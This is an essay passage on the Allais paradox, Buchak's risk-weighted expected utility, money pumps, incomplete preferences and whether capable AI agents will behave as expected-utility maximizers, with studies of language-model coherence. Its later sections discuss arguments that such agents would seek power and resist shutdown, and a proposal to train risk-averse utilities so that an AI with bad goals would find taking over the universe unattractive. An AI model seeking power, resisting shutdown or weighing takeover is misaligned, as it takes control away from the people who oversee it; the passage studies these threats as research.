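Allais's idea that chances should not be valued separately needs a precise rule before anyone can test it. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends one called risk-weighted expected utility. One way to calculate ordinary expected utility is to start with the worst outcome and work upwards. Each step up to a better outcome adds the gain in utility, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak replaces this probability *p* with a weight *r*(*p*), where *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1:

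value = U(worst outcome) + sum of *r*(probability of reaching each step) × (gain in utility at that step)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is smaller than *p* for chances between 0 and 1, the person gives extra weight to worse outcomes.

Buchak's example applies *r*(*p*) = *p*² to Allais's original problem, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for the middle prize and 2 for the top prize. In the first choice, the sure middle prize is worth 1. The riskier option has a 99% chance of at least the middle prize and a 10% chance of the top one, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. Someone who values gambles this way takes the sure prize in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second, as Allais expected.

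The same weighting cannot produce the pattern in Yudkowsky's version. Setting the utility of nothing at 0, a person prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A only if

*r*(33/34) < U($24,000) / U($27,000) < *r*(0.33) / *r*(0.34).

With *r*(*p*) = *p*², both sides equal (33/34)², because 0.33/0.34 equals 33/34, so no ratio of utilities can lie strictly between them. The same is true of any other power of *p*. The person still weights risk, but by the same proportion in both pairs.

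To produce the pattern, the weight must fall by a larger proportion between 100% and 33/34 than between 34% and 33%. The average of *p* and *p*² does this. Its weight falls by about 4.4% in the first case and 3.7% in the second. With utilities of 100 for $24,000 and 104 for $27,000, the values are:

| Gamble | Value with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Value with *r*(*p*) = (*p* + *p*²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 |
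| 1B | 97.97 | 99.46 |
| 2A | 11.56 | 22.78 |
| 2B | 11.33 | 22.82 |

The second column of values only just gives the Allais pattern. With this weighting, the pattern appears only if the utility of $27,000 is between about 103.8 and 104.6. Buchak's theory can therefore accommodate the pattern in Yudkowsky's gambles, but a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes need not show it.

Buchak considers whether such a person can be exploited, using an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Jacob values every dollar equally and uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with a probability of 0.3. A second bookmaker will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Judging each offer alone, Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and would want at least 51 cents to take the other side, so he would refuse both offers and miss a sure profit of 40 cents.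 Buchak answers that if Jacob knows about both offers, he should compare all his possible plans, and that the best one is to accept both.

That reply works for Jacob because once he holds the bet, he is glad to sell it for 50 cents. It doesn't answer Gustafsson's pump, where the best plan is to refuse the lock and leave the switch at B, but the player no longer wants to follow that plan after winning the draw. A defender of Buchak's theory would have to accept losing a penny or defend resolute choice.

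A newer objection involves no exploiter. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that expected utility has trouble explaining caution over small sums. If someone at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, the theory implies that they would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Buchak's theory seemed to avoid this problem because it can explain caution through the weights instead of the utilities. Boning Yu (2026), in *Deliberation, Learning Conditional Probability, and Risk*, uses the Allais preferences to set limits on the weights, and proves that the theory then faces a problem like Rabin's. According to Yu, the proof needs weaker and more realistic assumptions than earlier results did. If Yu is right, Buchak's theory can fit the Allais pattern only by implying implausible choices elsewhere. That is a reason to doubt this particular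 defence, though another theory might fit the pattern without implying such choices.

### Giving up independence

*On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 post on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, argued that people should drop the axiom. It starts from a result published in 1988 by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that independence follows from two conditions. The first is that a person carries out the plans they make, and the second is that each choice depends only on what is still possible. The post points out that the first condition is enough to stop a money pump, so a person can reject the second and violate independence without losing anything.

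The logic is correct, and it is the resolute player's defence. The author of the post originally wrote that sophisticated players were safe too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that they can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free, as Gustafsson's pump shows. The author agreed and corrected the post, leaving resolute choice as the only defence.

Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma, in which a resolute person must either act against their preferences or change them. The author replied that a resolute person's preferences are about the whole course of events and never change. The post modeled this with ergodicity economics, the physicist Ole Peters's approach, which judges a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow over time. Commenters doubted that it helped. One argued that a person maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth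 would make the same choices while obeying independence. The author answered that the two approaches favor different choices when gains add to wealth instead of multiplying it. Another commenter noted that expected-utility maximizers also keep to their plans. The post did not give the example its argument needed, in which someone maximizing growth keeps to a plan they would reject if they considered it afresh.

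The same commenter found a mistake in the post's defence of Allais's own answers. The post said that people can reasonably take more risk when the rest of the gamble provides a safety net. This reasoning would support the reverse of the Allais pattern, because people play safe in Allais's first choice, where the shared 89% chance of the middle prize is a very good safety net, and take the risk in the second, where that chance is gone.

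Thornley preferred to defend the choices by counting the disappointment of just missing a prize as part of the outcome. Another reader suggested testing this with a case where the money goes to a charity and the person choosing will never learn the result. That person cannot be disappointed, so anyone who still shows the pattern must have some other reason. One reader said they would still show it because the charity might badly need the first million, but such a need should favour the safer option in both choices.

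The author's reply to Gustafsson's dilemma has a further difficulty. Suppose a person thinks at breakfast that there is a 34% chance of being offered 1A or 1B that day. Planning to take 1A then amounts to choosing 2A, and planning to take 1B amounts to choosing 2B. If they have the Allais pattern, they prefer the second plan, and if they are resolute, they will take 1B when the offer comes. They can choose 1A only if they treat the offer as a fresh start, and the theory of resolute choice needs a rule for when a person may do that. Without such a rule, someone who planned for every offer in advance would escape the money pump but would hardly ever show the Allais pattern.

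## Does the argument show that capable AI agents will maximize expected utility?

*Allais Malaise* gives advice to people and makes no prediction about AI. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to notice when an intuition was making them lose something they cared about. That advice supports a forecast about AI only if one assumes that sufficiently capable machines will follow it.

### How the advice became a prediction

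The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already made such a forecast. Yudkowsky adapted his example of circular preferences between cities from Omohundro, who used Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose and pointed out that a person with such preferences would waste a lot of time on taxi rides. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of such weaknesses, without assuming the axioms. In a talk on the website of Self-Aware Systems (2007), he applied the idea to machines. He expected any self-improving AI, whether it started out as a neural network, a theorem prover or anything else, to remove the flaws that wasted its resources and end up as the rational agent of economic theory.

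Yudkowsky connects the Allais choices to AI in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The first choice there is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the second is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. He repeats the switch argument with a coin toss in place of the hundred-sided die.

Yudkowsky concluded that an advanced AI would look to us at least roughly like an expected-utility maximizer, provided we could not see it defeating its own aims. He granted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but thought people could not spot the remaining mistakes of a much more powerful intelligence.

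The claim is about how the AI behaves, not how it works inside. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Leaving aside projects too big for the budget, the administrator's choices will fit a single price per life, such as $500,000, because otherwise moving money between projects would save more people. This is true even if the administrator never thought of a price. In the same way, an AI could act as if it had a utility function without storing one.

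The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, discusses an argument inspired by both writers. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that no utility function can represent is liable to follow dominated strategies, and so to lose things it values for nothing.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently capable AI agents will therefore behave as if they maximize expected utility.

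People who use the argument often add that such agents would seek power and resist being shut down.

### What the complete class theorem assumes

Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved the first premise. A footnote describes his essay's demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He pointed to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but admitted he could not reduce it to a simple demonstration.

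The theorem compares policies by how well they do in each possible state of the world. Suppose it may rain or stay dry, and an agent has three policies:

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Sunhat | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a fair coin between the umbrella and the sunhat gives an expected utility of 5 in either weather, so it dominates taking neither. Taking neither is never the best policy for an expected-utility maximizer, because either the umbrella or the sunhat has an expected utility of at least 5 whatever the probability of rain. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, every policy that is never best is dominated, so any undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

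However, the coin toss is worth 5 only to an agent that already averages utilities over known chances. With the weighting *r*(*p*) = *p*² from Buchak's theory, the toss is worth 2.5 in either weather, and taking neither is better. Wald's theorem explains why an agent should act as if it had probabilities when none are given. It can't show that the Allais pattern is a mistake, because the Allais gambles have known probabilities and the theorem assumes a way to value such gambles.

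### Does coherence predict any behaviour?

Even if capable agents must be coherent, we may be able to infer little from this about what they will do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. A player who pays to move Yudkowsky's switch and pays again to move it back also maximizes expected utility, if we choose the utility function to fit.

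The switch argument avoids this problem by assuming that the player wants money and does not care about the switch. A forecast about AI needs a similar assumption about what the AI wants. Shah thought there were plausible reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals in the world, but that those reasons had to come from something other than coherence.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in 2019 that coherence is hard even to define for observed behaviour. If utilities can attach to whole histories, no behaviour is incoherent. If they can attach only to the state of the world at a moment, the definition leaves out agents that care how things come about, such as people who want to keep their promises. The real world also never returns to exactly the same state, so an observer never sees an agent face the same choice twice. We can call a taxi ride from San Francisco to San Jose and back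 wasteful only if we already know the passenger wasn't enjoying the drive. Broome's problem of which differences an agent may reasonably care about therefore applies to machines too.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah in 2021 that there is still pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that has goals but pursues them inconsistently achieves less. If the system or its developers can correct this, they have a reason to do so, and the corrected system will pursue its goals more effectively. This pressure doesn't apply to the twitching robot, but companies have little reason to build one.

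Some training results fit Grace's view. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) cites a study in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded language models for accurate forecasts. The models' forecasts of related events also became more consistent, although the researchers did not reward consistency directly. This is evidence about probabilities, not preferences. The pressure toward consistency should also be strongest against mistakes that hurt a system's results in practice. An AI that would lose a penny to Gustafsson's lock has little to gain by changing if it never meets such an offer.

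### Agents with incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it is not about exploitation. Dutch book theorems, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley found that Omohundro had overlooked completeness as well.

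An agent can have incomplete preferences without being confused. Suppose it has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option or removing one would give it a preference. But it may also have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar (A-minus), even though it prefers A to A-minus. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

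A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album in exchange for its egg. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers to swap the egg minus a dollar for the album, and the agent may accept again. If it does, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

The agent's preferences do not force it to make both trades, however. Thornley proposed a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that follows this policy will refuse A-minus after giving up A, and so keep the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it does not prefer A-minus to B.

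The policy also works in longer series of trades if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. The policy could go against the agent's preferences only by ruling out the option the agent likes best at some point. But if that option is worse than something the agent turned down earlier, then every option the agent likes less is also worse than what it turned down. The agent would have foreseen this and taken the earlier option.

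This matters for the Allais pattern because Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes completeness. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes, the philosopher Isaac Levi showed in 1986 that incomplete preferences can produce the Allais choices without violating independence. The agent might have a preferential gap between the options in each pair, and choose 1A and 2B on other grounds. In Yudkowsky's game, such a player might pay a penny to move the switch to B. Having turned down the chance to leave it at A for free, they would follow Thornley's policy and refuse to pay to move it back. Unlike a resolute player with complete preferences, who gives up a sure $24,000 that they prefer, this player has no such preference to act against.

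Shah replied to Thornley that all theorems have assumptions, and that an English summary will leave some out. He gave a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other. The theorem assumes that no round trip can cost the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to go from one world to a second and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Shah acknowledged that putting a price on every move assumes completeness, and Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only circular preferences. By the end they agreed on most of the substance, including that completeness is open to doubt.

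John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two equally likely offers. One would give the first member 3 units of utility and take 1 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. Whichever offer came, the member who stood to lose would veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept either one, each gains 1 unit on average. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has a reason to commit itself to trade-offs that fill the gaps.

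This is a good reason to expect some gaps to close, at least in agents that can foresee such offers and bind themselves to a plan. But it does not establish the full argument, because each member of the committee already maximizes expected utility. The model therefore assumes independence and cannot show that an agent will come to satisfy it.

### How coherent are language models?

Few studies have directly tested language models on the Allais choices. One audit covered 1,600 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek to several kinds of problem. On average, the models violated independence in 36% of Allais-type cases. Those models are old, and newer ones that reason before answering behave differently.

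In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models that wrote out their reasoning first complied more often. Their independence test is weak evidence about the Allais pattern, though, because they instructed the models to maximize money. In one of their examples, both options pay $10 a third of the time, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20, so even a person who shows the Allais pattern would choose the option that can pay $30.

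In another task, Tak and colleagues offered the small model Qwen3-4B a sure sum or a gamble, without specifying a goal. With reasoning switched on, the model switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. A model that always chose the higher average payoff would pick 1B and 2B. But the gambles had a 30% to 70% chance of paying out, so the task did not test the difference between a 33/34 chance and certainty.

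Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes average winnings. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected utility theory. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference.

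These results fit the prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent, but they could also arise because a model trained on mathematics treats a gamble as an exercise with a correct answer and calculates the average payoff. In that case, they would not show how the model chooses when pursuing a goal of its own. The gambles also came from only three basic pairs.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports similar results for nine models. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure sum and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. But versions of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, fit the choices of eight of the nine models best, partly because models preferred the sure sum when it equalled the gamble's average payoff. A slightly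 risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would do the same, so the better fit does not by itself show incoherence.

How a researcher presents a choice still affects how models respond. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses varied from one verbal scenario to another. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments without writing out their reasoning. The models were all risk-averse and ranked the investments consistently. But moving an option within the list, or adding a plainly worse third option, changed how strongly they favoured one investment over another. The effect of adding a third option violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition about the menu of options that is distinct from the independence axiom.

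A clearer inconsistency appears in *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In the paper's example, a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the first lead but puts a higher price on the second. The paper describes the leads as equal in expected value. They actually average $240 and $280, but the two answers conflict either way. Suppose a model would buy or sell the first lead for $230 and the second for $260. A trader could sell it the second lead for $260, swap that for the first, which the model prefers, and buy the first back for $230. The model would then be $30 poorer and have neither lead.

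Andrews cites two studies from 2025. Chadwick and colleagues found that such money pumps can exploit language models' circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals, and Andrews points out that a model can pass every test of coherence and still have the wrong goals.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied a different kind of coherence in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They divided models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. This share rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, but the effect of model size differed between experiments. A LessWrong post of 4 February 2026 objected that the paper overstated its case and that Anthropic's blog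 post about it was worse.

The measure has little bearing on expected utility. A model that chose 1A and 2B on every attempt would have no variance, so it would not count as incoherent. The share of error that comes from variance can also rise while a model improves. If error from bias falls from 8 units to 1 and error from variance falls from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 units to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

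### Caution without the Allais pattern

If capable AI systems do come to maximize expected utility, they could still be very cautious. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal published in June, recommends training AI systems to treat extra resources as less and less valuable. Its main example is the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI that starts with nothing gets a utility of 0.330 from a sure $40 and an expected utility of 0.316 from an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it takes the $40.

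This function is meant to make rebellion unattractive to an AI with bad goals. Utility can never exceed 1, and a few hundred dollars already brings it close to 1, so the AI values the whole universe little more than that sum. It would prefer a 51% chance of being paid $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. A risk-neutral AI would give up that 50% chance only for a guaranteed payment of more than half the universe.

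Such an AI would choose 1A and 2A in Yudkowsky's problem, because $27,000 is worth almost exactly as much to it as $24,000. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes it less cautious. Below about 0.00009 it switches to 1B and 2B, and no value makes it choose 1A and 2B. Forethought notes that these preferences satisfy all four axioms and avoid the usual money pumps, whereas theories like Buchak's violate the axioms. An AI under pressure to be coherent would therefore have no reason to abandon this kind of caution, though the pressure might gradually remove risk aversion that took the form of the Allais pattern.

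Developers may be able to train such preferences. Buchanan and Foster adjusted an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion and found that its investment choices fitted the targets closely. It is less clear that caution learned on small gambles would persist when an AI had a real opportunity to take over. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to far larger stakes. The proposal also offers little protection against an AI that is almost certain a rebellion would succeed, since such an AI might think it less likely to be paid than to win.
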